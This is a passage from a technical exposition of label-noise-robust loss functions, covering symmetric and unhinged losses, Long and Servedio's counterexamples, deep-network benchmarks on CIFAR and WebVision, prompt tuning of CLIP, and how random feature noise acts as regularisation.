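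This reweighting does no harm if some rule has no loss on either class, so Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for class-conditional noise requires a clean risk of zero. It also requires every loss to lie between 0 and C/(k − 1), and each class's correct label to be more common than any single wrong label. For two classes, this means a and b must both be below one half, which is stricter than the usual condition that they add up to less than 1. The 0-1 loss and mean absolute error satisfy the bound on the loss, but a clean risk of zero is rare in practice. Ghosh and colleagues call the zero-risk requirement restrictive, and report that symmetric losses were robust in their experiments even without it.

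Noise that depends on the input causes a similar problem, because each patient then counts 1 − 2r(x) times as much. Manwani and Sastry prove that the 0-1 loss tolerates any flip rates below one half if some rule in the model class makes no errors on clean data. In their example without such a rule, the best linear rule misclassifies two of 16 points, and another linear rule misclassifies four. The two rules share one error. The better rule's other error is at a point with 12.5% noise and counts 0.75, while the worse rule's other three are at points with 40% noise and count 0.2 each, or 0.6 in total. The worse rule therefore has the lower noisy risk.

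For two classes, Ghosh and colleagues prove that if the flip rate never exceeds r_max, the clean risk of the rule chosen on noisy data is at most 1/(1 − 2r_max) times the lowest possible clean risk. If r_max is 40%, this factor is five. Risk here means the average of the symmetric loss used in training, which can be above zero even when the classes are separable. In their earlier paper, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the sigmoid and ramp losses can still tolerate such noise on separable classes if their curves are steep enough.

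### A convex loss that is symmetric

Because the 0-1, sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex, van Rooyen and colleagues propose a convex alternative, the unhinged loss:

ℓ(z) = 1 − z.

The unhinged loss, 1 − z, is the hinge loss without the flat part. It is symmetric because its values at z and −z add up to 2. Apart from scaling and shifting, it is the only useful convex loss that is symmetric. Symmetry requires ℓ(z) = C − ℓ(−z) for some constant C. If ℓ is convex, the right-hand side is concave, so ℓ must be a straight line. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove a similar result for several classes, assuming that the loss treats all classes alike and never increases with the score of the recorded class.

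Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to the unhinged loss because this loss has no lower limit, whereas a convex potential never falls below zero. In the earlier large-margin example, with a score of 110 and 10% noise, the logistic loss is 110 on a flipped copy and almost nothing on a correct one, for an average of 11. The unhinged loss is 111 on a flipped copy but −109 on a correct one, for an average of −87. The correct copies now outweigh the flipped ones, so the large score no longer has to shrink.

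But if some rule has positive margins on average, doubling its weights always lowers the loss further, and no minimum exists. Training therefore has to limit the weights. For a linear score without an offset, let m be the average of y times the feature vector x. The average loss is 1 − w·m, and adding the penalty (λ/2)|w|² gives a minimum at

w = m/λ.

To compute m, one adds up the feature vectors of the positive examples, subtracts those of the negative examples, and divides by the number of examples. The result is a centroid classifier, which compares a new input with the average positive and the average negative example, weighting each average by the size of its class. Symmetric noise multiplies m by 1 − 2r, so its direction doesn't change. The choice of λ doesn't affect any prediction either. (Sensor errors that average zero also leave m unchanged, which matters when both kinds of noise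 occur.)

Other convex losses behave the same way if the penalty on the squared weights is strong enough. A strong penalty keeps every score between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss equals 1 − z, so a support vector machine becomes a centroid classifier. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that a classifier trained with any twice-differentiable convex potential also approaches a centroid classifier as the penalty grows. A clinic could therefore make logistic regression tolerate symmetric noise by penalising its weights heavily, but the resulting model would in effect be a centroid classifier.

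In experiments on Long and Servedio's points with 800 noisy training examples, the unhinged loss had no test errors at noise rates of up to 40%. The hinge loss had an average error of 15% at 10% noise and 42% at 40% noise. Results on real data were more mixed. On the iris flowers dataset at 40% noise, the average error was 13% with the unhinged loss and 35% with the hinge loss. On another dataset, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% at noise rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, while the hinge loss had errors of 5%, 15% and 21%. The unhinged loss was therefore better on that dataset only at 20% noise.

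### Robust but inaccurate

In *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio object that a loss can satisfy the definition of noise tolerance by being equally bad with and without noise. They give an example with three positive points:

- (1, 0), which makes up a quarter of the data
- (γ, √(1 − γ²)), which makes up another quarter
- (γ, −2γ), which makes up half.

The rule "positive if x₁ is positive" is again always right. With γ = 0.05, the average of the points is about (0.29, 0.20). The third point's score is 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, which is slightly negative. The centroid classifier therefore misclassifies half the data even without label noise, and noise doesn't make it worse. The same happens for every γ below 0.09.

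The unhinged loss fails because a given increase in margin lowers it equally whether the example is classified correctly or not. The two points far from the origin dominate the average, even though other rules would also classify them correctly. The exponential and logistic losses give more weight to misclassified examples, and without noise, minimizing them produces a rule that separates the data.

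Both of Long and Servedio's examples contain only positive points, so an offset would solve them trivially, as van Rooyen and colleagues note about the four-point example. Reversing the signs of both the features and the label for half of the points prevents this. Every margin under a rule without an offset stays the same, and a convex loss gains nothing from adding an offset because the data are now symmetric around the origin.

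The example proves only that the unhinged loss has no general guarantee of accuracy. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. They explain that a centroid classifier is closely related to a Naive Bayes classifier that models each class as a round normal distribution. When the classes have that shape and are equally common, as in the two-feature example before the sensor noise, the centroid rule is the best possible one.

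### Is the loss or the model class to blame?

The logistic loss fails on the four points only because a linear rule cannot give them all the score that minimizes the expected loss. With 10% noise, each point is labelled positive 90% of the time, so this score is 2.2 for every point. Two weights without an offset cannot produce it at all three of the points' locations. A model class that can produce it makes no errors on these points.

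Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, use this observation to reply to Long and Servedio. Their boosting algorithm can train linear rules, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same convex losses. On the four points, a decision tree needs only one step, since its root can predict 90% for every point. In their experiments, trees and nearest neighbours always reached the Bayes prediction, while linear rules fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough. They also extend the negative result for linear rules to losses that treat the two classes differently, which can do worse than a coin toss. In the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), they conclude that neither the loss nor the algorithm causes the failure.

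Parts of this reply were already known. Van Rooyen and colleagues had proved that symmetric noise is harmless for any loss whose best score has the same sign as the Bayes classifier's prediction, if the model class contains every possible rule. Long and Servedio had written that their argument depends on linear rules, and had pointed to boosting methods that tolerate symmetric noise by building branching programs, which send examples down different paths as a decision tree does.

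The theorem is therefore about a combination of loss and model class, and changing either one can prevent the failure. A linear rule trained with the 0-1, sigmoid or unhinged loss classifies all four points correctly at any noise rate below one half, so the failure is partly due to the loss. The claim that "convex losses can't tolerate label noise" is too broad because it leaves out the restriction to linear rules.

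Changing the model class also has drawbacks. A flexible model needs more examples to find the right rule, and with limited data it can memorise wrong labels. Results about expected losses don't rule this out, and Mansour and colleagues don't study how well the trees predict new examples, because they assume that training covers the whole domain. The four points are also an easy test for a tree, since a single constant prediction classifies all four correctly. A clinic with a few hundred patients and many blood markers may have good reasons to keep a linear rule, in which case Long and Servedio's warning still applies.

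### Symmetry and boundedness

Symmetry and boundedness are separate properties of a loss. The unhinged loss, for example, is symmetric but has no bound in either direction. A loss can also be bounded without being symmetric. People often explain the robustness of the sigmoid and ramp losses by their boundedness, however, because it limits how much loss one wrong label can add.

The ramp loss is the hinge loss capped at 2 and then halved, and it is symmetric only because the cap is at 2. Suppose the cap is at 5 instead, and γ is 0.02 in the four-point example. At 10% noise, the cap prevents the failure, since the rule with the lowest average loss, 0.138, classifies every point correctly. At 40% noise it does not, since the wrong rule with weights (1, 9.8) has an average loss of 0.459, while every correct rule has at least 0.472.

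Losses that are not convex can fail in a similar way. Van Rooyen and colleagues found this with TangentBoost, a published loss that is also bounded. With γ = 1/60 and 30% noise, its minimiser misclassifies half of the four points. So does the minimiser of the t-logistic loss, which is not convex and grows without limit, although very slowly.

Boundedness protects against outliers. Symmetry guarantees that the effects of random flips cancel on average, which helps little when a single patient is extreme. If her features are a hundred times as large as everyone else's and her label is wrong, she shifts the centroid as much as a hundred ordinary patients with wrong labels. Under a bounded loss, she can't add more than the loss's maximum value. Van Rooyen and colleagues mention this resistance to outliers as a separate kind of robustness, which some losses may have without tolerating symmetric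 noise.

The two properties also affect training differently. Lemire Paquin and colleagues point out that mean absolute error reduces the influence of misclassified examples, which are more likely to have wrong labels. The unhinged loss instead keeps the influence of correctly classified examples high, so that they outweigh the wrong labels. Reducing the influence of misclassified examples can make training very slow, because it also reduces the influence of correctly labeled examples that the network hasn't learned yet.

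## What do label-robust losses cost in deep networks?

The symmetry theorem compares the rule with the lowest expected loss on clean data to the rule with the lowest expected loss on noisy data. A deep network may never reach either one, because training starts from random weights and takes a limited number of steps on a finite sample. The rule it does reach depends on the gradients during training, which the theorem does not cover.

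When a finite training sample contains wrong labels, the lowest loss isn't desirable. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and a network gives the true class of every image a probability of 1. Its mean absolute error, one minus the probability of the recorded label, averages 0.4. A network that has memorised every label, right or wrong, averages zero, so its loss is lower even though the loss function is symmetric. In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang (2023) trained a network on MNIST with mean absolute error and a constant learning rate, and with enough extra training it fitted the wrong labels. They could also make cross-entropy look robust on MNIST just by raising or lowering the learning rate.

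A label-robust loss can also cause the opposite failure, where the network hardly learns at all. On CIFAR-100 with clean labels, Ou and Zhang's network classified 71.0% of test images correctly after training with cross-entropy and 9.9% after training with mean absolute error. Training accuracy with mean absolute error was also only 10.3%, so the network had not overfitted. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes rather than a hundred, test accuracy was 93.0% with cross-entropy and 91.9% with mean absolute error.

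### Why the learning stalls

Let p be the probability that the network gives to the recorded class. Training changes p by changing the class's score, and the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that score determines how strongly an example influences training. The cross-entropy loss, −log p, has a gradient of size 1 − p. The mean absolute error loss, 1 − p, has a gradient of size p(1 − p), which is small when p is near zero because changing the score then barely changes p. Generalised cross-entropy uses a parameter q to interpolate between the two losses, and its gradient has size p^q (1 − p).

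| Probability p of the recorded class | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Once a network has learned what cats look like, it may give the label "lorry" a probability p of only 0.01 on an image of a cat. If the image is mislabelled "lorry", cross-entropy produces almost the largest gradient possible, and mean absolute error produces almost none. But an unusual lorry with the correct label can also have a p of 0.01, and a loss that depends only on p must give the two images the same weight.

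Every example is hard at the start of training, because an untrained network gives each of 100 classes a probability of about 1%. Mean absolute error then gives every example a gradient of about 0.01. With ten classes the gradient is nine times as large, which is why training on CIFAR-10 is much less difficult. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 would not solve the problem, because an example whose correct class has a probability of 0.5 would then have a gradient of 25, fifty times its value under cross-entropy.

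Ou and Zhang also trained on parts of WebVision, a large collection of web images with noisy labels. Training with mean absolute error gave accuracies of 3.7% with 50 classes, 0.5% with 200 and 0.25% with 400. The last two figures match random guessing. Cross-entropy gave accuracies between 66% and 70%.

### Compromise losses

Zhang and Sabuncu introduced generalised cross-entropy in 2018. Its formula is

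(1 − p^q) / q,

which approaches cross-entropy as q approaches zero and equals mean absolute error at q = 1. The compromise is incomplete at both ends. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, found that it scored 64.6% on clean CIFAR-100, against 71.4% for cross-entropy. Under several kinds of label noise, its test accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off or fell as the network began to fit the wrong labels.

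Symmetric cross-entropy, which Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a weighted sum:

(1 − q) × cross-entropy + q × mean absolute error.

Despite its name, symmetric cross-entropy does not satisfy the symmetry condition. With equal weights, its gradient at p = 0.01 is 0.50, so hard examples still influence training. Wrong labels do too, because the cross-entropy term is unbounded. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Hu and Ma measured 38.8% for symmetric cross-entropy and 40.0% for ordinary cross-entropy.

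Ma, Huang and colleagues restored the symmetry in 2020 by dividing cross-entropy by its sum over all possible labels:

−log p_y / Σ_k (−log p_k),

where y is the recorded class. The values for all labels now add up to 1. However, the denominator grows as the network becomes more confident, and the gradients fade before the network has learned enough. This normalised cross-entropy reached only 29.7% on clean CIFAR-100 in Ou and Zhang's tests.

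Ma and colleagues therefore combined normalised cross-entropy with a second loss, such as mean absolute error. They called normalised cross-entropy "active" because it only raises the probability of the recorded class, and the second loss "passive" because it also explicitly lowers the probabilities of the other classes. Ou and Zhang object that mean absolute error can count as either type, depending on how one writes the formula. They instead attribute the benefit of combining the losses to timing, because the gradients of normalised cross-entropy are largest at the start of training and fade quickly, while those of mean absolute error start small and peak later. Training with both losses gave 68.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100, still almost three points below cross-entropy.

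### Robust losses as curricula

A curriculum, in machine learning, is a schedule that gives some training examples more weight than others as training proceeds. Ou and Zhang show that many robust losses contain one implicitly. They define a soft margin,

Δ = s_y − log Σ_{i≠y} exp(s_i),

where s_i is the score of class i. The probability of the recorded class is then 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). For any loss that depends only on this probability, the gradient is a fixed direction, the one that raises Δ, times a weight. The losses differ only in the weight, which is what the table of gradients lists. Cross-entropy gives the most weight to the hardest examples, and mean absolute error to those of moderate difficulty, with a peak at p = 0.5.

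This peak helps because networks tend to learn correct labels first. Correctly labelled examples of a class pull the network's parameters in similar directions, while wrongly labelled ones pull in many different directions. Under mean absolute error, the examples that improve first also gain weight, which speeds up their learning further. Wrongly labelled examples fall behind and lose weight, and the network may even unlearn their labels. On CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, the average weight of a correct label was 1.32 times that of a wrong one under mean absolute error, but 0.53 times under cross-entropy. Compared with clean training, accuracy fell by 10.4 points under mean absolute error and 28.5 points under cross-entropy. These figures come from the best of five runs. The advantage is temporary because well-learned examples eventually lose their weight too. The wrong labels can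 then dominate, as they did in the long MNIST runs.

The same analysis suggests a repair. Ou and Zhang stretched the weight curve of mean absolute error so that examples with a typical starting margin get substantial weight, regardless of the number of classes. On clean CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 71.0%. With 40% symmetric noise, the stretched loss reached 60.6%, compared with 39.9% for cross-entropy in an earlier paper's tests. On WebVision with 400 classes, it reached 71.9%, slightly above cross-entropy's 70.2%, though in a single run. With more than two classes, the stretched loss is no longer symmetric, so the symmetry theorem does not explain its accuracy.

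### Measuring the distance from symmetry

In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the variation ratio, v, to study how far a loss can depart from mean absolute error and stay robust. The ratio is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of p divided by its shallowest. It is 1 for mean absolute error, which is a straight line in p, and infinite for cross-entropy, whose slope grows without limit as p approaches zero.

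Scale the loss so that its shallowest slope is 1. With k classes and symmetric noise at rate r, they prove that the minimiser of the noisy risk has a clean risk at most

r (v − 1) / ((1 − r)k − 1)

above the lowest possible. For ten classes, this is 0.08(v − 1) at 40% noise and 0.8(v − 1) at 80%. At v = 1 the bound is zero, which is the symmetry theorem again.

They also prove that a loss can be fully noise-tolerant without being symmetric. This holds if v is at most the probability of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong label. With ten classes and 80% symmetric noise, the correct label has a probability of 20% and each wrong label 8.9%, so v can be as high as 2.25.

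Their main example, variation cross-entropy, is −log(p + a), with v = (1 + a)/a. The condition shows why some noise is much harder to tolerate. With 100 classes and 40% symmetric noise, each wrong label is so rare that v can be as high as 148, which allows an a of about 0.007. The gradient at p = 0.01 is then 0.59, larger than the 0.49 at p = 0.5, so hard examples keep their influence. But if all the wrong labels in a class go to one other class, v can't exceed 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which requires an a of at least 2. The gradient at p = 0.01 is then only a twentieth of that at p = 0.5, almost as small a fraction as under mean absolute error. Wang and colleagues warn that the network fits poorly if v is too small, and in most of their benchmark tests they add normalised cross-entropy to the loss.

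### Keeping the symmetry

Lemire Paquin and colleagues keep exact symmetry and change the gradient instead. The symmetric part of cross-entropy, in the split described earlier, is the multi-class unhinged loss,

−s_y + (1/k) Σ_i s_i,

which is the average score of all classes minus the score of the recorded class. Under the conditions given earlier, it is the only convex symmetric loss for several classes, apart from scaling and shifting. As with two classes, convexity and symmetry together force the loss to be linear. Treating all classes alike then leaves one coefficient for the recorded class's score and a shared one for the rest. The losses for all k labels add up to a constant only if these coefficients are in the ratio −(k − 1) to 1.

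The gradient of this loss on the recorded class's score is 1 − 1/k for every example, or 0.99 with 100 classes, so hard examples never lose their influence. The loss has no lower limit, however, and the scores could grow until the computation fails. The paper therefore rescales each image's list of scores to a fixed length. It also proposes a mixture, α-MAE:

(1 − α) × unhinged + αk × mean absolute error.

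The factor k gives both parts the same gradient when all scores are equal, as they roughly are at the start of training. On clean CIFAR-100, α-MAE reached 74.0% accuracy, while mean absolute error alone reached 16.7%. A second loss, SGCE, is the symmetric part of generalised cross-entropy.

Hu and Ma build losses from functions of one variable in two ways. One, "target separation", takes the loss for the recorded class and subtracts a times the sum of the losses for all the other classes. When a = 1/(k − 1), the result is symmetric because it equals k/(k − 1) times the symmetric part of the original loss. Other values of a can still give noise tolerance if the function's slope stays within certain limits.

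"Binary reduction" compares the recorded class with every other class, using p_y/(p_y + p_i), and averages a two-class loss over these comparisons. The average is symmetric exactly when the two-class loss is. The method is meant to make wrong labels harder to memorise, because if fitting one also raises the probabilities of unrelated classes, the comparisons with those classes add to the loss. Hu and Ma combine the two constructions in losses called BEF and BQF, which use an exponential and a quadratic function, respectively, for the slope.

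### Simulated flips and human errors

All three groups tested their losses on CIFAR-10 with a small eight-layer network and on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with cross-entropy first in each pair. The human labels come from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, for which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers relabelled the images. About 40% of the labels are wrong in CIFAR-100N and in the "worst" version of CIFAR-10N, which uses a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one.

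| Data and labels | Normalised + variation cross-entropy (Wang and colleagues) | α-MAE (Lemire Paquin and colleagues) | BQF (Hu and Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 90.5 / 91.8 | 93.5 / 92.6 | 90.4 / 91.6 |
| 40% symmetric | 58.5 / 87.7 | 69.7 / 88.2 | 58.1 / 87.6 |
| 80% symmetric | 19.0 / 64.5 | 32.6 / 62.1 | 19.2 / 64.7 |
| 40% class-conditional | 73.7 / 79.2 | 75.4 / 77.0 | 73.6 / 81.1 |
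| 40% instance-dependent | 57.3 / 86.9 | – | 57.9 / 86.7 |
| Human, "worst" | 62.0 / 81.3 | – / 81.3 | 61.8 / 81.8 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 71.0 / 72.5 | 77.3 / 74.0 | 71.4 / 71.5 |
| 40% symmetric | 38.0 / 64.8 | 47.8 / 65.9 | 40.0 / 64.6 |
| 80% symmetric | 8.0 / 30.2 | 14.7 / 29.9 | 7.8 / 29.8 |
| 40% class-conditional | 41.5 / 51.2 | 45.5 / 42.0 | 41.8 / 60.3 |
| 40% instance-dependent | 41.7 / 64.5 | – | 41.9 / 64.1 |
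| Human | 49.3 / 57.4 | – / 59.4 | 49.7 / 59.8 |

Under symmetric noise, the gains over cross-entropy are very large, and the three new losses hardly differ. The gains are smaller with human errors at the same noise rate. On CIFAR-100, BQF beat cross-entropy by 24.6 points with 40% symmetric noise but by only 10.1 points with human labels. Cross-entropy did better on the human errors than on the simulated ones, and BQF did worse. Simulated instance-dependent noise, which should be more realistic than symmetric noise, gave almost the same results.

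The advantage of the older losses shrinks even more with human labels. On CIFAR-100, generalised cross-entropy was 17.5 points better than cross-entropy with 40% symmetric noise, but only 1.9 points better with human labels. Symmetric cross-entropy scored 48.5% with human labels and normalised cross-entropy 22.8%, both below ordinary cross-entropy. Tests on random label flips are therefore a poor predictor of how much a loss will help with human labelling mistakes.

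WebVision also has real label errors. On its first 50 classes, Hu and Ma report 72.2% for BEF and 65.5% for cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues report 69.7% for variation cross-entropy, compared with 61.2% for cross-entropy, which they took from an earlier paper. The two cross-entropy figures differ by more than four points, so training details may account for part of these gains.

### Where cross-entropy does better

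With clean labels and 100 classes, cross-entropy beat every robust loss in Lemire Paquin and colleagues' comparison, by 0.9 to 60 points. The new losses in the other two columns appear to do better than cross-entropy on clean data, but better tuning of cross-entropy might have removed that advantage. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss, and their cross-entropy result on clean CIFAR-100 is about six points higher than those in the other two columns.

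Class-conditional noise is the other weak point. With 40% of this noise on CIFAR-100, cross-entropy again did best in their main comparison, at 45.5%, but only by 0.1 points over the best robust loss. They had tuned all the losses on 80% symmetric noise, and those settings may have suited class-conditional noise badly. The learning-rate schedule mattered even more. In the main tests the rate fell along a cosine curve. When they instead kept it constant for the first 95% of training and then divided it by ten, α-MAE rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%. Generalised cross-entropy still finished just behind cross-entropy, at 49.0%. A ranking of losses under one schedule may therefore not hold under another.

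Mean absolute error learns CIFAR-10 without great difficulty when the labels are clean, but under 40% class-conditional noise it reached only 58.7% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for cross-entropy. The theorem that makes it robust to this kind of noise requires zero risk on clean data, and a network partway through training is far from that.

Cross-entropy can also outperform label-robust losses when few labels are wrong. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, study two losses that stop training the network to fit examples when p, the probability it gives the recorded label, is too low. Piecewise-zero loss is −log p when p is above a cut-off and zero below it. Blurry loss is −p^γ log p, which falls as p falls below e^(−1/γ), or 13.5% at γ = 0.5, so training pushes such examples away from their recorded labels. Used from the start, these losses would ignore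 most correct labels or push the network away from them, so Pellegrino and colleagues train with cross-entropy for one epoch, a single pass through the data, before switching to piecewise-zero loss. *NLKI* (2025) similarly fine-tunes small vision-language models with cross-entropy for two epochs before using a robust loss.

Pellegrino and colleagues wanted to find wrong labels, so they report how well each trained network helps detect them, not how accurately it classifies images. Their measure, the F1 score, is high only if most flagged labels are wrong and most wrong labels are flagged. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random flips, piecewise-zero loss scored 0.912, generalised cross-entropy 0.909 and cross-entropy 0.769. With 10% flips, cross-entropy beat generalised cross-entropy on three of four datasets, and it beat active negative loss, a successor to the active-passive losses, on all four. The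 new losses were usually ahead of both, but the comparison favoured them because their settings were the best found for each dataset and noise rate, while the older robust losses kept their recommended settings.

The performance of piecewise-zero loss also depended on the detection method. With a method that tracks each example's margin during training, it scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 at 10% noise, compared with 0.745 for cross-entropy. At 40% noise, it scored 0.886, below cross-entropy's 0.920.

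### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The ranking of the losses changes when training starts from a pretrained model, because the model doesn't start with equal probabilities for all classes. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, can classify photographs without further training. Prompt tuning adapts it by learning a short sequence of artificial words to put before each class name, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In *NLPrompt*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) found that prompt tuning with mean absolute error learned quickly and that its accuracy hardly changed as they added label noise, while accuracy with cross-entropy dropped sharply. One explanation, based on the curriculum view, is that CLIP already gives many correct labels a fairly high probability, so the examples with almost no gradient are mostly those with wrong labels.

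*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, twice before taking the logarithm. The resulting loss varies by at most 1, whatever the number of classes. With 100 classes, it differs by less than 0.01 from a constant minus p, where p is the probability the model gives the labelled class, so it is very nearly mean absolute error. The paper tests this loss on nine image datasets with simulated noise. On photographs of cars, with 40% of each class's labels changed to one other class, it reached 75.2% accuracy. Cross-entropy reached 49.5%, below the 65.3% that CLIP achieved without tuning.

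So mean absolute error, one of the worst losses for training on 100 classes from scratch, is one of the best for adapting CLIP. Normalised cross-entropy had mixed results with 60% symmetric noise, beating cross-entropy on a dataset of everyday objects (91.2% to 89.4%) but losing to it on photographs of pets (77.1% to 83.1%). Pan and colleagues still prefer cross-entropy for clean data. Their full method sorts the examples by whether their labels look right or wrong, then uses cross-entropy for those that look right and mean absolute error for those that look wrong.

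The differences are smaller for language models. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) fine-tunes text classifiers by training small added weight matrices, and uses a robust loss, reverse cross-entropy, only for examples that a detector flags as suspicious. Reverse cross-entropy is mean absolute error multiplied by a constant. Replacing it with cross-entropy lowered accuracy by one to two points on three datasets, at simulated noise rates of 20% and 40%.

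Hu and Ma fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the million noisy labels of Clothing1M, a clothing dataset with real labelling errors. Cross-entropy reached 68.0% accuracy and BEF, the best loss they tested, reached 70.0%. Both are below the 75.2% that Patrini and colleagues got from 50,000 checked labels alone.

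## What does random feature noise do to the loss?

A random error in the features shifts the margin up or down, and its effect on the average loss depends mainly on the curvature of the loss function.

### Averaging over the errors

Take a linear score, f(x) = w·x, and add an independent random error with mean zero and variance s² to each feature. The score then changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance s²|w|², where |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Let u be the resulting change in the margin z. If u is small,

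ℓ(z + u) ≈ ℓ(z) + u ℓ′(z) + ½ u² ℓ″(z),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss and ℓ″ is its second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. Since u averages zero, the middle term disappears on average, which leaves

average loss ≈ ℓ(z) + ½ s²|w|² ℓ″(z).

Where the loss is linear, equal errors that raise or lower the margin change the loss by the same amount in opposite directions. Where the loss curves upwards, the harm from lowering the margin outweighs the benefit from raising it. The table gives the extra term when the score error has variance 1.

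| Loss | Second derivative ℓ″(z) | z = −2 | z = 0 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 3.69 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Logistic | p(1 − p) | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), with q = 1/(1 + e^z) | −0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Unhinged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the squared loss, the formula is exact and the extra term is s²|w|² for every patient, which statisticians call a ridge penalty. In the example with one bad sensor, the extra term was 3w₂², which the corrected loss subtracted.

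For the logistic loss, the extra term is largest at the decision boundary, where the predicted probability of disease, p, is one half. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, point out that the noise therefore favours confident predictions as well as small weights. The extra term is also the same for both labels, so they could estimate it from unlabelled documents, which improved their text classifiers.

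The unhinged loss is a straight line, so errors that average zero do not change its expected value. The symmetry of the sigmoid loss makes ℓ″(−z) equal to −ℓ″(z), so the noise raises the average loss of a correctly classified patient and lowers that of a misclassified one, whose loss can rise only a little further but might fall a lot.

The formula doesn't work for the hinge loss, whose slope jumps at z = 1 and is constant on either side. Averaging over Gaussian noise rounds off this kink. *Noise Injection* connects this averaging to the heat kernel, the formula for how heat spreads from a point. When the noise in the score has variance 1, averaging raises the hinge loss by 0.40 at z = 1 and by 0.08 at z = 0 and z = 2.

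### How good the approximation is

With the logistic loss, normal errors of variance 1 in the score raise the expected loss at the boundary by 0.113, while the approximation gives 0.125. At a margin of 5, the true increase is 0.0042 and the approximation gives 0.0033. Wager and colleagues also found that the approximation is generally accurate, but somewhat too high near the boundary and too low for very confident predictions.

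In *On approximating dropout noise injection*, Schluter (2019) objects to using the formula for dropout, which deletes features at random during training. Deleting features can change a large score by any amount, but the Taylor series behind the formula converges only for changes below a limit. That limit is √(z² + π²), where z is the score, not 2π as Schluter states. At the decision boundary, where z = 0, the limit is only π, so the series fails there for even smaller changes.

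But the first few terms of a series can be accurate even if the series diverges. For the logistic loss, stopping at the second-order term causes an error of at most 0.016 times the average of |u|³. This bound is small when the noise changes scores by one unit, but too large to be useful when it changes them by ten. Schluter's warning therefore matters for confident models with many deleted features, but hardly matters for small sensor errors.

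### Why people add noise on purpose

A network with many parameters can fit random variation in its training sample. Adding fresh random noise to each input every time the network trains on it makes individual points harder to fit. Bishop (1995) derived the equivalent penalty for nonlinear scores in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

For the squared loss, small noise adds s² times the sum of two terms. The first is the squared slope of the network's output with respect to its inputs, which is |w|² for a linear score. The second is the prediction error, f(x) − y, times the curvature of the output. This second term is awkward because it can be negative without limit.

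Bishop shows that it drops out at the minimum. With plenty of data, a flexible network's best output at x is the average label at x, apart from a correction of order s². The errors f(x) − y then nearly cancel when averaged over the labels at that x, even if each one is large. Only the squared slope is left, so training with weak noise gives the same network as training without noise and penalising steep outputs. (A Tikhonov regulariser is a penalty on squared derivatives.)

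The same argument works for cross-entropy, where the penalty is s²|∇p|² / (2p(1 − p)) and ∇p is the slope of the predicted probability p with respect to the features. For a linear score, the slope is p(1 − p)w, so the penalty becomes ½s²|w|²p(1 − p), as in the table. The equivalence holds only when the noise is weak, the sample is large and the network is flexible enough to fit the average label.

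Noise on the outputs does nothing comparable. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, found that weak output noise only adds a constant to the training objective, so it can't improve generalisation. With the squared loss, a random error added to the target raises the average loss by the variance of the error, whatever the network predicts. (Flipping a label is different, since the error then depends on the label and doesn't average zero.)

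### Averaging in closed form

The direct way to train with noise is to make many corrupted copies of each example. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) instead calculates and minimises the average loss over infinitely many copies.

For a linear score and the squared loss, this needs only the mean and variance of each corrupted feature. Suppose each feature is set to zero with probability q and otherwise divided by 1 − q, which keeps its average unchanged. The penalty is then

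q/(1 − q) × Σ_j w_j² x_j².

Unlike the ridge penalty, this charges nothing for the weight of a feature that is absent from the example.

For the exponential loss, the average is a product with one factor for each feature:

q + (1 − q) exp(−y w_j x_j / (1 − q)).

A film review with 100 different words has 2^100 possible patterns of deletion, but the product covers them all with 100 factors. The average logistic loss has no such formula, so Van der Maaten and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the logarithm of one plus the same product. This bound did better than the second-order approximation in most of their tests. According to *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014), the average hinge loss has no closed form under such corruption either.

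On Amazon product reviews, with about 2,000 training examples and 20,000 possible words, averaging the loss over random word deletions lowered the test error by up to 22%. The best deletion rates were between 80% and 90%, and the error rose sharply beyond that. Van der Maaten and colleagues suggest that few words in a review carry any sentiment, so heavy deletion stops the classifier from relying on the rest.

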